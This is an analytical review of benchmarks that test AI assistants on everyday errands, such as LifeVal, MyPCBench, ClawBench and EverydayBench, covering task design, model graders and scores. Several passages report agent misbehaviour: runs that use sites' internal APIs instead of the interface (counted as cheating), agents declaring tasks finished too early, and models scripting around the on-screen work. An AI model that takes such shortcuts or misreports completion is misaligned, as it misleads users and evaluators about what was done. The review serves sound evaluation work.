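Every task went through at least three rounds of human review. Another writer checked that it was accurate, realistic and complete, a trained reviewer checked that it was hard enough but possible, and an expert gave final approval. Models also attempted the tasks and helped find faulty rubrics or missing information, but people decided whether to accept their corrections.

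This process should produce requests with plausible details and criteria that mattered to a real person. But the writers are not typical users. Someone who has handled several insurance claims knows which papers to attach and what to ask for, while a person making a first claim may need help working that out. The difficulty check also means that a LifeVal score doesn't measure how often an assistant succeeds at ordinary chores.

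It is also unclear how closely the finished test follows the survey. OpenAI evaluated its models on 169 tasks, far fewer than the target of 702. If all 148 categories have at least one task, only 21 tasks are left to reflect the large differences in value between categories. Following those differences more closely would leave many of the smaller categories with no tasks. The paper doesn't explain how OpenAI arrived at the 169 tasks, each of which counts equally towards the score.

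### Scores and graders

OpenAI ran five of its own models on the tasks, in simulated websites and accounts. 박정환 (2026), in *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크*, a post on a Korean developers' forum, extracted these scores from the data behind the interactive charts on OpenAI's website:

| Model | Release | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 73.0% |
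| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 80.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 80.6% |

All five used the "xhigh" reasoning setting. The scores average several attempts at each task and probably include partial credit, so GPT-6 Astra's 80.6% doesn't mean it finished 136 of the 169 errands.

Most of the improvement came between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The 0.6-point difference between the last two models is too small to show that either is better. At the highest setting, "max", GPT-5.6 scored 82.6% at an estimated API cost of $9.65 per attempt, and Astra scored 82.5% at $20.04. At those prices, a $20 monthly subscription would pay for one or two attempts, so subscribers may well get a cheaper setting than the one tested.

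The examples OpenAI published give a flattering impression. *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准* (杨, 2026) reports scores of 93.1% for finding the kindergarten, 90.4% for the diabetic parent's meals and 98.0% for organising volunteers before a flood. All three are well above any model's average score.

Two graders built on GPT-5.6 produced the scores. The main one checks the model's answer, its files and a record of changes to the simulated accounts against each rubric item. It gives credit for an action only if the model completed it. The other checks for cheating, which here means using the simulated websites' internal programming interfaces instead of using the sites as a person would. A run that does this scores zero.

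To check the main grader, GPT-5.6, OpenAI had 17 people grade one attempt by GPT-5.5 at each of 30 tasks. Their grades averaged 83.6% and GPT-5.6's averaged 84.2%, with a correlation of 0.86 between the two sets. This is good evidence that GPT-5.6 isn't generally too lenient or too strict when grading GPT-5.5. The check doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 favours its own work, since it made none of the 30 attempts.

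OpenAI had also been using LifeVal for a year to track its models and decide what to improve, according to its announcement. Some of the rise from 49.3% to 80.6% may therefore come from getting better at this particular test. OpenAI tested no competitor's model, reported no score for a human assistant, and hasn't released the full set of tasks, so outsiders can't tell whether 80% is good for tasks like these or whether Claude or Gemini would do better.

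### The failures that remained

OpenAI also sorted the failures by type. Only GPT-5.2 sometimes used up its text allowance before giving a final answer. Later models, which had more training in using browsers, computers and connected apps, did not have this problem.

Two other kinds of failure became more common with Astra: leaving a required action undone, and reporting that it couldn't find or verify something. OpenAI relates this to alignment and to the model's threshold for acting, and calls Astra its most aligned model so far. That explanation is plausible for the second kind, because an honest "I couldn't confirm this" is better than an invented answer. But an unfinished action may result from either caution or inability, and counting failures doesn't show which.

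The most consistent failure across the five models was giving incorrect information or a poor recommendation. Often the model had missed an important fact in the user's past conversations. For example, an assistant planning dinner might easily find recipes online but miss an earlier message that mentions an allergy.

OpenAI examined this weakness by removing or moving personal information. Removing the extra facts that writers had supplied for a task lowered scores substantially. Removing their past conversations and memories had a much smaller effect. Moving the extra facts into the past conversations lowered scores about as much as deleting them, so the model got hardly any benefit from information it had to find in its user's history.

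The results for individual criteria were similar. The model met 55.8% of the criteria when the necessary fact was in the extra material, but only 33.3% when it was in past conversations. OpenAI then looked at criteria that relied on past conversations and that the model always met. In every case, the fact was also available elsewhere or the model could have guessed it from a conversation's title. The model often searched the history by keyword, which is of little use if the user wrote "peanuts make my throat swell" and the model searches for "allergy".

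Removing personal history changes LifeVal scores very little, even though this feature most distinguishes LifeVal from other tests. A model could get much better at using past conversations and gain only a few points, while users who expect their assistant to remember things would notice the improvement every day.

### Files, unstated rules and revisions

*AgentIF-OneDay* relies on experts and human writers instead of a survey. Its 104 tasks differ from most everyday tests in the form of the request, since 62 of them come with files and many ask for a file in return. The tasks are of three types:

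- **Long explicit instructions** make up 54% of the tasks. In one, a traveller wants to attend a conference in San Diego. The agent has to confirm the venue on the official website and check it against other sources, then confirm the dates and look for a schedule before it suggests a cheap and a fast way to get there from New York.
- **Unstated rules** are the difficulty in 25%. A user who owns an iPhone 13 Pro Max asks for the lowest total cost of a new phone. The prices, trade-in values and carrier plans are in an attached PDF, and the agent has to work out from it how they combine.
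- **Revisions** make up 21%. The user supplies a floor plan for an event and a spreadsheet of constraints, such as which stands must be far apart. The agent has to change the plan to meet them all and still leave people room to walk.

In this last example, the agent gets the earlier draft as a file, so it has to revise existing work but doesn't have to remember a long conversation about it.

Agents earn points for meeting a rubric's requirements and lose points for serious mistakes. An agent that earns 7 points and loses 2 on a 10-point task scores 50%. The lowest possible score on a task is zero. Manus (64.5%), Genspark (63.5%) and ChatGPT's agent (62.6%) had similar overall scores, while MiniMax's agent scored 56.2%. The test is unusual because it used finished products, but all four may have changed in the year since.

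Averaged over the four products, the agents scored 61.3% on tasks with unstated rules, 59.2% on those with long explicit instructions and 68.3% on revisions. Genspark did best on unstated rules. These scores don't quite support the claim that inferring unstated rules is the agents' weakest skill, but the researchers' examples show how such tasks go wrong. When both were asked to list research articles in the style of an attached presentation, ChatGPT's agent mostly copied the layout but included too few articles, and Genspark left out a citation that the style required.

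The rankings by area of life need similar caution. About 60% of the tasks concern work, and only 18 tasks (17%) concern private life. Manus led ChatGPT's agent by less than four points on those 18, which could easily be luck. The overall score also can't be a weighted average of the scores for work, study and life, because all three of Genspark's are higher than its overall score.

Private tasks may make up a small share partly because they are hard to write. Each task took three hours on average, and writers soon ran out of situations from their own lives. The researchers therefore had models extract the steps from tasks people had written, find new files on the web and build more tasks with the same steps. People then reviewed and corrected the new tasks. This method produces more tasks with less labour, but each new task still follows the structure of one that a person thought was worth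 asking.

*AgentIF-OneDay* has one clear advantage over LifeVal because its tasks are public. Outside researchers can check whether a task is realistic and whether its rubric rewards the right things. They can also use the tasks to test other agents, as *OneDayAgent* (2026) does when it describes a new harness and compares it with other agents on the benchmark.

A reader might question how everyday the tasks are. The researchers instructed writers to produce questions that non-experts couldn't answer, that had a single correct answer and that a web search wouldn't easily settle. A shopper's request for a bag under $75 would have failed at least two of these requirements. For the tasks that models generated, the researchers also replaced words such as "nearby" and "last week" with fixed places and dates so that the answers would stay valid. They removed any step that required the agent to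 register for an account or log in, although many of the errands people most want to hand over begin with one of those steps.

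## How can an assistant be tested on private accounts and real websites?

The errands people most want to hand over tend to involve their accounts, history and money. To reorder a regular takeaway, an assistant has to log in to a delivery app, look through past orders and pay. Each real test run therefore buys another meal. It also adds to the order history, and the restaurant may change its menu between runs, so later runs differ from the first. A test should harm nobody and start from the same point every time, which is hard to arrange with a real person's accounts on a real company's website.

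### Four places to run a test

Simulated worlds, like the ones Wajo built for Fo and OpenAI built for LifeVal, avoid both problems because the tester can restore everything after each run. But real shops and people may behave in ways the designer didn't think of.

An assistant can be tested on saved copies of real web pages. Mind2Web tests whether a model can predict the right actions on saved pages from 137 sites (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *ClawBench*). The pages never change, but the model can't carry out a task on them from start to finish.

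On the live web, an assistant has to deal with current prices, pop-ups and checks for robots. The correct answers can go out of date, as Huang and colleagues found with *EverydayBench*, and most live tests have been limited to looking things up because buying or booking would affect a real business. Tests on real accounts, such as the ones Radochia used for Muse and Dots, also include the user's own history.

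| Place | Realism | Repeatability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated world | Includes private data and payments, but all invented | High, because the tester can reset it | High |
| Stored copy of the web | Real pages, but only the recorded ones | High | High |
| Live web with safeguards | Real sites, usually without a personal history | Low, because sites change | Depends on blocking the right action |
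| Real accounts | Highest | Lowest | Lowest |

### Michael Scott's computer

*MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest simulation of a private life so far. Its user is Michael Scott, the manager of a paper company in the television comedy *The Office*, who has a Linux desktop and 17 web applications with every account already logged in. The applications imitate familiar services such as Gmail (HooliMail), Chase bank (Gringotts) and DoorDash (HangryDash). A coding agent wrote them, and they work, so Michael can transfer money, book a table or download a boarding pass.

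His accounts include 1,812 bank transactions, 2,398 emails, 679 calendar events and 402 food-delivery orders. The records are consistent because a program generates them from one description of his life. A dinner at Cooper's Seafood House produces a reservation, a calendar entry, a bank charge, web searches for romantic restaurants and a message asking a colleague what to wear. The assistant's actions also update related accounts, so ordering food adds a bank charge and a confirmation email. The researchers planted some contradictions to test whether an assistant reads more than one source.

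They drew the tasks from 2,749 anonymised requests and uses from OpenClaw's online community. They dropped near-duplicates, requests that no simulation could handle (such as phoning someone's mother), and any that needed an application they hadn't built. That left 184 tasks, in which they changed the names and dates to fit Michael's life. In one, he wants the assistant to send Pam $100, but only after checking that she is in his contacts. In another, he has booked trips to Jamaica and Barbados four weeks apart and wants to know whether his credit card can cover both. A longer task is to revive a fan club by finding recruits, drafting an invitation and putting a watch party in the calendar.

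At least two of the researchers checked each task. Before every run, the software restores the computer to the same saved state. After the run, a model grader checks one rubric criterion at a time against the agent's actions and screenshots. Each task has 6.5 criteria on average, and the agent must meet all of a task's criteria to fully solve it.

| Model | Tasks fully solved | Score with partial credit |
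|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.4% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.1% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 19.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 7.6% | 42.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 2.7% | 7.0% |

Tasks that involved many applications were much harder. Opus solved 66% of the tasks that needed one application and 36% of the 22 that needed seven or more. GPT-5.5 solved only one of those 22.

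Jang and colleagues sorted 884 failures on individual criteria by cause. In about three-quarters, the agent either declared the task finished too early or never opened an application it needed. Invented personal details caused only 31. Unusually, the Claude models tended to fetch data with a short program instead of using the application on screen. This is fine if Michael only wants an answer, but it can leave him without the file or the change he asked for.

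Each model had only one attempt per task, so small differences mean little. The comparison also depended on a short instruction telling the OpenAI models not to use typed commands as a substitute for doing the work on screen. Without it, giving GPT-5.5 access to typed commands lowered its partial-credit score by about 24 points in a preliminary run. Michael's fame is another possible weakness, since a model's training data may include facts about his colleagues, though it can't include his bank balance.

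### Which restaurant is the usual one?

Jang and colleagues argue that an agent that can place a delivery order but can't find out where the user orders from every Friday isn't yet much use as a personal assistant. People who ask for "the usual" expect a helper to know which restaurant they mean. If the assistant has to ask for the restaurant, the dish and the address, it saves the user little or no effort compared with ordering in the app.

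In an empty test account, this request has no right answer, so the designer has to name the restaurant, and the task then tests only whether the agent can find the right buttons. With Michael's 402 orders, the agent has to notice which restaurant keeps appearing on Fridays and ignore a large one-off order for the office. It also has to recognise when the history is ambiguous, perhaps because he recently switched from one pizza place to another. An assistant that guesses wrong will still place a valid order and confirm it.

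MyPCBench has 11 tasks that require an agent to infer a habit. In one, Michael asks what he usually tips on food deliveries so that he can set a default. That figure isn't stored anywhere, so the agent has to work it out from past orders. Opus solved nine of the 11 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved five.

Some details aren't in the history, so the agent has to ask the user for them. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can tell which missing details to look up and which to ask about. It gives the agent 130 incomplete requests across 26 apps, in a simulated iPhone environment with 3,051 past events. As in *AppWorld-UL*, a simulated user answers the agent's questions.

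### Generating a private life

A test could use volunteers' real inboxes, but these contain messages from friends who never agreed to take part. Removing names and places protects the friends, but may also remove connections that a task depends on. Invented data avoids these problems, and because the designer made up the events, they can tell when an assistant gets them wrong.

In *ASTRA-bench*, Xiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) start with a person's biography, relationships and weekly routine, then write the events of that person's life, each with a time, place, participants and outcome. A model then produces the emails, messages and calendar entries that each event would leave behind. A theatre trip might leave a ticket confirmation by email and a text about where to meet, neither of which contains all the details. Other steps look for and correct contradictions, and check that dates and people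 match across the apps.

People then wrote 2,413 scenarios based on these lives. Every scenario has a fixed "now", which the assistant needs to work out which meeting "next Friday" refers to. A few scenarios contain false information, and a few others leave out something the assistant has to ask about.

Models, including leading ones of the time such as Claude Opus 4.5, did much worse on the complex scenarios. Their main difficulty was giving tools the right inputs. For example, an assistant might correctly decide to move a dinner in the calendar but give the tool the wrong date.

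*ASTRA-bench* is smaller than its number of scenarios suggests. Many of the scenarios reuse the same material, because they draw on 111 events and 622 records from the lives of four or five people (the paper gives both counts). The histories average 14 days, which is too short to show a monthly bill or a yearly holiday recurring.

### Three months of clutter

*Claw-Anything* (May 2026) gives an assistant more than three months of activity to search. Its environments contain about 192,000 words of records on average, compared with 12,100 or fewer in six similar tests. A typical task involves ten services, such as email, a calendar and social platforms. Of the 200 tasks, 50 also require a simulated Android phone.

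A model writes this history one event at a time. The software picks either a meaningful event, such as a clash between two appointments, or clutter, such as an abandoned draft. The model adapts the event to the user's life and updates the apps, the activity logs and the description of the user. After enough rounds, the model turns the next event into a task and writes a solution and a grading program. A strong agent then tries the task using the solution, to check that it is possible, and people review the result. The instructions to the agent always include the task's date, so the task is the same whether the test is run in May or December.

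GPT-5.5 did best, passing 34.5% of tasks on a single attempt. It passed 53.5% at least once in three attempts but only 20.0% all three times. Someone who delegates an errand every week would care most about the last figure. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 31.8%, 48.0% and 13.5% on the same measures. GPT-5.5 passed 40.2% of the tasks that needed only typed commands, but only 17.3% of those that also needed the phone's screen. These models are from spring 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

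In a separate experiment, the researchers removed the activity history from tasks designed to depend on it, and the pass rate fell from 21% to zero. This is good evidence that agents couldn't guess the answers. However, tasks became harder with a longer history, more clutter, and more contradictions between services. Agents often found the relevant information and then failed to act on it correctly.

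The test also includes proactive tasks, in which the agent has to notice without being asked that help would be useful. Agents passed 6.7% of these, compared with 25.9% of ordinary requests. That is a poor result for assistants that companies promote as always on, though the right suggestion is also harder to define when nobody has asked for one.

*Claw-Anything* also reports a result that calls for caution about its own scores. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on 1,500 successful runs in environments from the same generator, and its pass rate rose from 9.8% to 33.5%, almost level with GPT-5.5. The training and test environments had different users, so the model hadn't memorised the answers. It may have become a better assistant, or it may have learned the patterns the generator uses to create users' lives, and only a test in environments that this generator didn't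 make could distinguish the two explanations.

### Blocking the last click

ClawBench instead sends agents to real websites. Its first version, from April 2026, has 153 tasks on 144 sites, including buying skincare, applying to rent a flat and arranging a meeting. The agent can search, fill in forms and add items to a basket, but the test software blocks the step that would place the order or submit the application. ClawBench's creators are not the Zhang and colleagues who compared harnesses.

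Pressing a button such as "Place order" makes the browser send a request to the company's server. A person first completes each task and identifies this final request. During the test, software monitors everything the agent's browser sends. When a request matches, the software saves its contents and blocks it before it reaches the company. A model grader then compares the agent's run with the person's.

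The public code page for TIGER-AI-Lab's *ClawBench* gives the example of ordering one pad thai from Uber Eats with the note "no peanuts". The agent receives a disposable email account and the address of an invented customer, Alex Green. To pass, it has to reach the final step with exactly one pad thai, the right address and the note about peanuts.

Blocking one request can't make every errand safe, so Zhang and colleagues left out tasks with several irreversible steps, real payments that they couldn't safely intercept, and sites that require a phone code or government ID. In the human runs, the software caught every final request it was supposed to catch and blocked no ordinary navigation. During the agents' runs, the browsers sent 177,687 other requests of types that can change something on a server. The researchers inspected the 464 that looked most like commitments and found none that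 was irreversible. The safeguard seems to work for these tasks, but the test omits some of the riskiest errands and gives little evidence of what an assistant would do with years of somebody's data.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 33.3% of the 153 tasks, Qwen 3.5 passed 26.1%, and GPT-5.4 passed 6.5%. There were 68 tasks that no model passed. The people who made the reference runs typically finished a task in under four and a half minutes.

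Some runs failed near the end. Sonnet put a cleanser and a serum in its basket at a skincare shop, went to the checkout and stopped halfway through typing the address. In other runs, the website blocked the agent. GLM-5 tried to apply for a flat on Zillow but couldn't get past a bot check, so it moved to another rental site, where it didn't submit an application either. Of the 26 Sonnet failures that the researchers examined closely, eight involved such barriers and seven ended just before the final submission.

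The pass rates need some caution because only 111 runs triggered the block, so at least 104 of the 215 passes across all eight models came from runs that never sent the final request. The rules allow this if a site stops the agent at an acceptable point after it has done everything else. Some tasks may also lack a working description of the final request. The settings for the pad thai order contain a placeholder that no request can match, which seems to contradict the claim that the software catches the order.

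The grader's reliability also varies. It agreed with a human reviewer on 93% of Sonnet's runs and 85% of GPT-5.4's. The grader passed 10 of GPT-5.4's runs and the human passed 13, but they disagreed on 23, so they didn't agree on a single pass. GPT-5.4 clearly did badly by either account, but the results don't reliably show which tasks it passed.

A second version of *ClawBench* has 130 newer tasks. TIGER-Lab's leaderboard scores them in two stages. First a program checks whether the agent sent the right kind of final request, then a model checks whether the request's contents match the instruction. Claude Opus 4.7, in the Hermes harness, passed the first stage on 54.6% of tasks. Its final score was 44.6% if the grader accepted anything that didn't contradict the instruction, but 24.6% if it rejected unclear cases. GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% and 18.5% under the same two rules. The tasks and harness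 have changed since the first version, so the rise from 33.3% on that version to 44.6% on this one doesn't measure progress.

### Why finished products stay outside

None of these tests put Muse or Dots on Michael Scott's computer. Such products usually run on their makers' servers and connect to services such as Gmail through arrangements between the companies, which HooliMail doesn't have. Researchers also can't replace the product's browser, set its date or restore its memory after each task.

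An assistant may not even be able to reach the simulated sites. *WebChoreArena* (2025) describes an attempt to test Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent that used a browser, on WebArena, a set of working replica websites. Operator couldn't establish a secure connection to the sites, so the researchers left it out. A tester might solve this by putting the replicas on the public internet, but the product could still block an unfamiliar site.

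Most researchers therefore test the same company's model in a harness they control, as Jang and colleagues did, or choose an open-source assistant. *WildClawBench* runs 60 tasks in a working copy of OpenClaw, and the best overall score has risen from 62.2% to 67.2%.

Other studies test the product on live websites. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) tested Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, on tasks that end in a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Comet did best, though many of its results were unusable. Companies' own harnesses handled complicated pages and pop-up advertisements better than other harnesses did. Tests that use a researcher's harness may therefore underestimate how well the products work for customers on real websites.

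ClawBench lets a tester open its browser in a window and have an outside agent operate it, while the software records the run and blocks the final request. The test can then include the agent's own model and controls, but the agent has to work through a browser inside a browser, without the customer's accounts. Testing account access as well requires outsiders to use real accounts while a person watches, which limits them to a few errands where a mistake would be tolerable.

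### Are invented worlds too tidy?

A common objection to simulated worlds is that they leave out the complications of real ones. A replica shop may have 90 products instead of millions, and its pages load immediately. Simulated people also differ from real ones. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) cites a study that replaced a test's simulated customers with 451 real people. The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than the real people, and gave more complete information at the start.

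Designers have responded by making simulated sites messier. *WebForge* (2026) generates websites with pop-ups, cookie notices and slow connections. *StressWeb* (2026) introduces disturbances in a controlled way, so that researchers can see which one makes an agent fail. *TimeWarp* (2026) stores several versions of the same site to imitate redesigns. These additions help, but designers can only include the problems they think of, and simulated sites seldom have measures to keep agents out, which were a major obstacle in ClawBench.

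*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that an agent's failure on a live site may reflect the agent's limits, the site's restrictions, or both. A fresh browser in a researcher's container may also look more suspicious to the site than one a customer has used for years. A developer needs to know why a booking failed, even if the customer doesn't care, and a simulated site can make the cause easier to identify.

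Direct evidence on whether simulated results carry over is thin. *WebChoreArena* reports scores for three models on its replica websites and on real-world tasks:

| Model | Replica websites | Real-world tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 5.7% |

The models stayed in the same order, but the two stronger ones lost about a third of their score. The three models were far enough apart to be easy to rank, so the result doesn't show that a simulation could separate closely matched ones. *WebForge* also reports that its ranking broadly matches one from an independent test with harder web tasks. However, that comparison was informal and covered only a few models, one of them in a different version.

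Model rankings can also differ between simulated worlds. Claude Opus 4.6 was far ahead of GPT-5.5 on Michael Scott's computer, but GPT-5.5 finished slightly ahead of the newer Opus 4.7 in *Claw-Anything*. Opus 4.7 led on the live sites of ClawBench's second version. Both the harnesses and the worlds differed, so the reversal can't be attributed to either alone.

The kinds of failure may carry over to live sites better than the scores do. In MyPCBench, agents failed 354 times by declaring themselves finished too soon, and GPT models accounted for 235 of those failures. On ClawBench's live sites, GPT-5.4 quit 85 of its 153 runs, and half its runs used four or fewer browser actions. The two benchmarks tested different model versions in different harnesses, but the MyPCBench result would have given a developer good reason to check for early quitting on live sites.

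## How is a request with many good answers graded?

A grader using an answer key for "find me a good bag under $75" would penalize responses that recommended a suitable bag missing from the key, and the key would go out of date as prices changed. A list of twenty acceptable bags would have the same problems once shops changed their stock.

AssistantBench avoids the difficulty by setting questions with definite answers, as Princeton explains on its leaderboard for the test, but requests for a recommendation seldom have a definite answer. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) points out that scoring only a short final answer leaves the rest of the work unexamined. An assistant could therefore name the right bag and invent the comparison that supports it. A check of the final state of a simulated shop, like the ones Wajo AI ran on Fo, would show which bag the assistant ordered but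 not whether it suited the trip.

A person or a model therefore has to judge the answer. People can do this well, but *EverydayBench* alone produced 1,771 results, so test designers usually use a model grader. In the simplest setup, the grader receives the request and the result and returns one overall mark.

### One mark for everything

Huang and colleagues tried this arrangement on 50 finished results. They used a short general prompt to ask a model for a score from 1 to 5, and graded each result five times. Although the results didn't change, the five scores for each one had an average standard deviation of 4.5 points out of 100. Assuming each step on the scale is worth 20 points, the variation would be about this large if, for half the results, one score differed from the other four by one step.

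To give a single mark, the grader has to decide whether the price is right, whether the bag would be comfortable all day, and how much each should count. A general prompt doesn't specify these weights, so a small change in the grader's reasoning can change the mark. A developer also learns little from a 3 out of 5, which could mean a wrong price or a missing comparison.

### Fixing the standard in advance

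*EverydayBench*, published in November 2026 by researchers at Stanford and nine other institutions, specifies what a good result must achieve but lets the agent choose the result. Its 77 tasks cover eight areas, including shopping, travel, health and business.

At least three people worked on each task and had to agree at every step. Before the scored runs, they wrote an average of 7.6 success criteria per task. Some criteria come directly from the request, and others cover needs that the user would expect an assistant to notice. The researchers then tried the criteria on good and bad pilot results, and revised them until valid alternatives scored well and known faults lost marks.

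Each criterion is graded in one of three ways. The studio search, which has limits on monthly cost and move-in cash, shows how they work. The figures below are invented, but the checks are the ones used in the test.

**Direct checks** need no judgement. Suppose the limits are $1,800 a month and $3,500 to move in. The agent recommends a studio at $1,650 a month plus $90 for utilities, and a program confirms that this makes $1,740. The agent then lists the move-in costs as the first month's rent, an equal deposit and a $50 application fee, but adds them up to $3,300. The program gets $3,350. The correct total is still within the limit, but the check fails because the criterion requires exact arithmetic.

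**Source checks** test whether the rent is $1,650 and whether the studio is available on the stated date. The agent must cite the property's own page for that listing. When grading begins, software fetches the page and a model grader decides whether its contents match the claim fully, partly or not at all. If the page now shows $1,725, the claim fails, even if it was right when the agent made it. If the page won't load, the claim counts as unverified rather than false.

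**Rubric components** cover what the first two routes can't settle, such as whether the recommendation makes sense for this renter. The researchers divided each task's expected result into an average of 4.3 components and described what would earn a score of 1, 3 or 5 on each. For the recommendation, a bare list of links might earn 1 and a choice with thin reasons might earn 3. To earn 5, the agent might have to weigh a longer commute against a smaller deposit clearly enough for the renter to decide. The model grader, GPT-5.4, scores each component using these descriptions and the findings from the first two routes.

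The source check shows whether a page supports a claim, but the page itself may be wrong, and better software can't remove this limit. For example, an assistant will pass if it accurately repeats a landlord's listing for a studio that somebody rented yesterday.

### Where to put the pass mark

The overall score is a weighted average of the component scores, expressed as a percentage of 5. A task passes if that score is at least 85% and no component is below 3. With four equally weighted components, scores of 5, 4, 4 and 4 give exactly 85%, so the task passes. Scores of 5, 5, 5 and 2 also give 85%, but the task fails because one component is below 3. Four scores of 4 give 80%, so a result that is good on every component but excellent on none also fails.

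The $50 mistake in the studio search wouldn't automatically fail the task. Findings from the direct checks and source checks inform the component scores, but they can't by themselves turn a pass into a fail. Huang and colleagues chose this rule because an isolated problem, such as a page that won't load, may hardly matter to the user. The rule also means a result can pass with an error the grader knows about.

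The choice of 85% largely determines the headline figures, as the researchers showed by recalculating the pass rates at other cutoffs:

| Overall score required | All runs, 19 main configurations | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53.9% | 85.7% | 74.0% |
| 80% | 44.1% | 75.3% | 67.5% |
| 85% | 31.7% | 54.5% | 49.4% |
| 90% | 18.4% | 33.8% | 33.8% |
| 95% | 7.4% | 11.7% | 10.4% |

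It is therefore fair to say, from the same 77 results, either that Claude Opus 5.5 fails almost half of everyday tasks or that it does a decent job on six in seven. The ranking of the configurations depends much less on the cutoff. Every ranking at cutoffs between 75% and 90% had a correlation of at least 0.94 with the ranking at 85%. Without the rule about components below 3, only five more of the 1,463 runs would have passed.

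A stricter rule would require a result to meet every criterion, but this becomes very demanding as the number of criteria grows. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) sets 32 everyday projects in a simulated world of 70 web applications. It grades them with final-state checks and rubrics, using an average of 195 criteria per project. An agent with a 99% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, would meet all 195 only 14% of the time. The best configuration fully completed 38.5% of the subtasks, and no configuration completed a whole project.

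Long lists of criteria are only part of the reason. Chua also reports that agents did much worse on subtasks within a project than on the same subtasks alone, graded on the same criteria. In a whole project, later stages depend on earlier decisions, so one mistake can spoil much of what follows.

### How far to trust the grader

Huang and colleagues compared the *EverydayBench* grader with people in two ways, using Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 0 when two graders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In the version used here, small disagreements count less than large ones.

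For source checks, two people judged 90 pairs of claims and web pages. Their kappa with the grader averaged 0.71, compared with 0.81 with each other. For rubric scores, two people scored 72 components from 16 tasks. The grader's agreement with them averaged 0.63, almost the same as their agreement with each other, 0.64.

The second result is less reassuring than it sounds because two people with the same rubric often gave different scores. Some of the uncertainty therefore comes from the judgements themselves, and a better grader might not remove it. Both people also received the findings from the earlier checks, so comparing their scores can't show whether those findings were right.

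Repeated scoring gave more clearly favourable results. On the 50 results that the single-mark grader had scored, the full method's standard deviation was 1.4 points. A grader with the rubric but no findings from the other checks fell between the two, at 2.6 points. Averaging several components probably explains part of the improvement, because a score that is 20 points off moves the total by only 5 points when it is one of four equal components. The further drop from 2.6 to 1.4 suggests that settling the facts before asking for a judgement also helps. The full method was also the strictest, averaging 50.1% on these results, compared with 61.0% for the single-mark grader and 66.7% for the rubric-only grader.

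The researchers then planted 472 errors in results and counted how many each grader caught:

| Planted error | Single mark | Rubric only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation to a page on another site | 97.4% | 99.1% | 97.4% |
| Citation to a different page on the same site | 77.8% | 86.3% | 88.9% |
| Changed value, such as a price | 74.2% | 67.5% | 85.8% |
| Slightly altered name | 73.9% | 79.8% | 90.8% |
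| All errors | 80.7% | 83.1% | 90.7% |

All three graders caught crude errors, but the full method was better at catching the kind that would hurt a shopper. It still missed about one in seven changed values, and it wrongly flagged 14 of 120 unaltered claims (11.7%). The researchers didn't measure false alarms for the simpler graders, so we can't tell from the table how much of the full method's advantage comes from flagging claims more readily.

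Because the grader checks live pages, scores for the same results fell by more than seven points over 30 days in the regrading experiment described earlier. Grading promptly largely solves this problem. When the researchers ran three agents again 30 days later and graded the new results immediately, scores showed no general decline and the agents ranked in the same order. But if the researchers later replaced GPT-5.4 with a better grader, they couldn't fairly apply it to old results unless they had kept copies of the pages.

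A grader from one company may also favour that company's models, a question LifeVal left open. Two Claude models ranked highest in *EverydayBench* under an OpenAI grader, so any such bias was too weak to put an OpenAI model on top, though it could still have narrowed Claude's lead.

### Which models passed

*EverydayBench* ran its models in harnesses built mainly for programmers, such as Claude Code and Codex, not in consumer apps. The agents had no user's memory or accounts to draw on. They received the request first and then a form for submitting the result, with up to 50 minutes for each step. An empty field could remind an agent of something it had forgotten, but an ordinary user wouldn't send such a form. The researchers also repeated any run that timed out or crashed until one finished, whereas a user would count the crash as a failure.

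Under these fairly generous conditions, 32.30% of the 1,771 runs passed. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 shared the highest pass rate, 54.55%, but did not lead on every kind of task:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Best pass rate | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking things up | 16 | 56.25% | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Comparing and choosing | 25 | 48.00% | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Planning | 12 | 66.67% | Claude Fable 5.1 |
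| Analysing and checking | 11 | 54.55% | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Sol (maximum effort) |
| Making a document or tool | 13 | 76.92% | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 |

The groups are small, and a single task is worth between 4 and 9 points, so the leaders could easily change with another set of tasks. The top score was lowest for comparing and choosing, which our bag shopper needs. The strongest models were better at producing a finished document to order than at choosing between products.

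More computing was not always better value. GPT-6 Sol passed 29.87% of tasks at its lowest effort setting and 45.45% at its highest, which cost about five times as much, but its pass rate fell slightly at two of the steps in between.

The same model's pass rate also varied widely between harnesses. GPT-5.6 Luna, an inexpensive OpenAI model, passed 32.47% of tasks in Codex, 22.08% in Goose, 20.78% in Pi and 12.99% in Qwen Code. Huang and colleagues conclude that the harness matters substantially, but Luna ran at high effort in Codex and medium effort in the other three. The fair comparison is among those three, whose best and worst results differ by about 9 points, or seven tasks.

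The other comparison in the paper has the same flaw. At medium effort, GPT-6 Sol passed 32.47% of tasks in Qwen Code and 28.57% in Codex, a difference of three tasks. The paper compares the Qwen Code result with Codex's 38.96% at high effort, which makes Codex look better.

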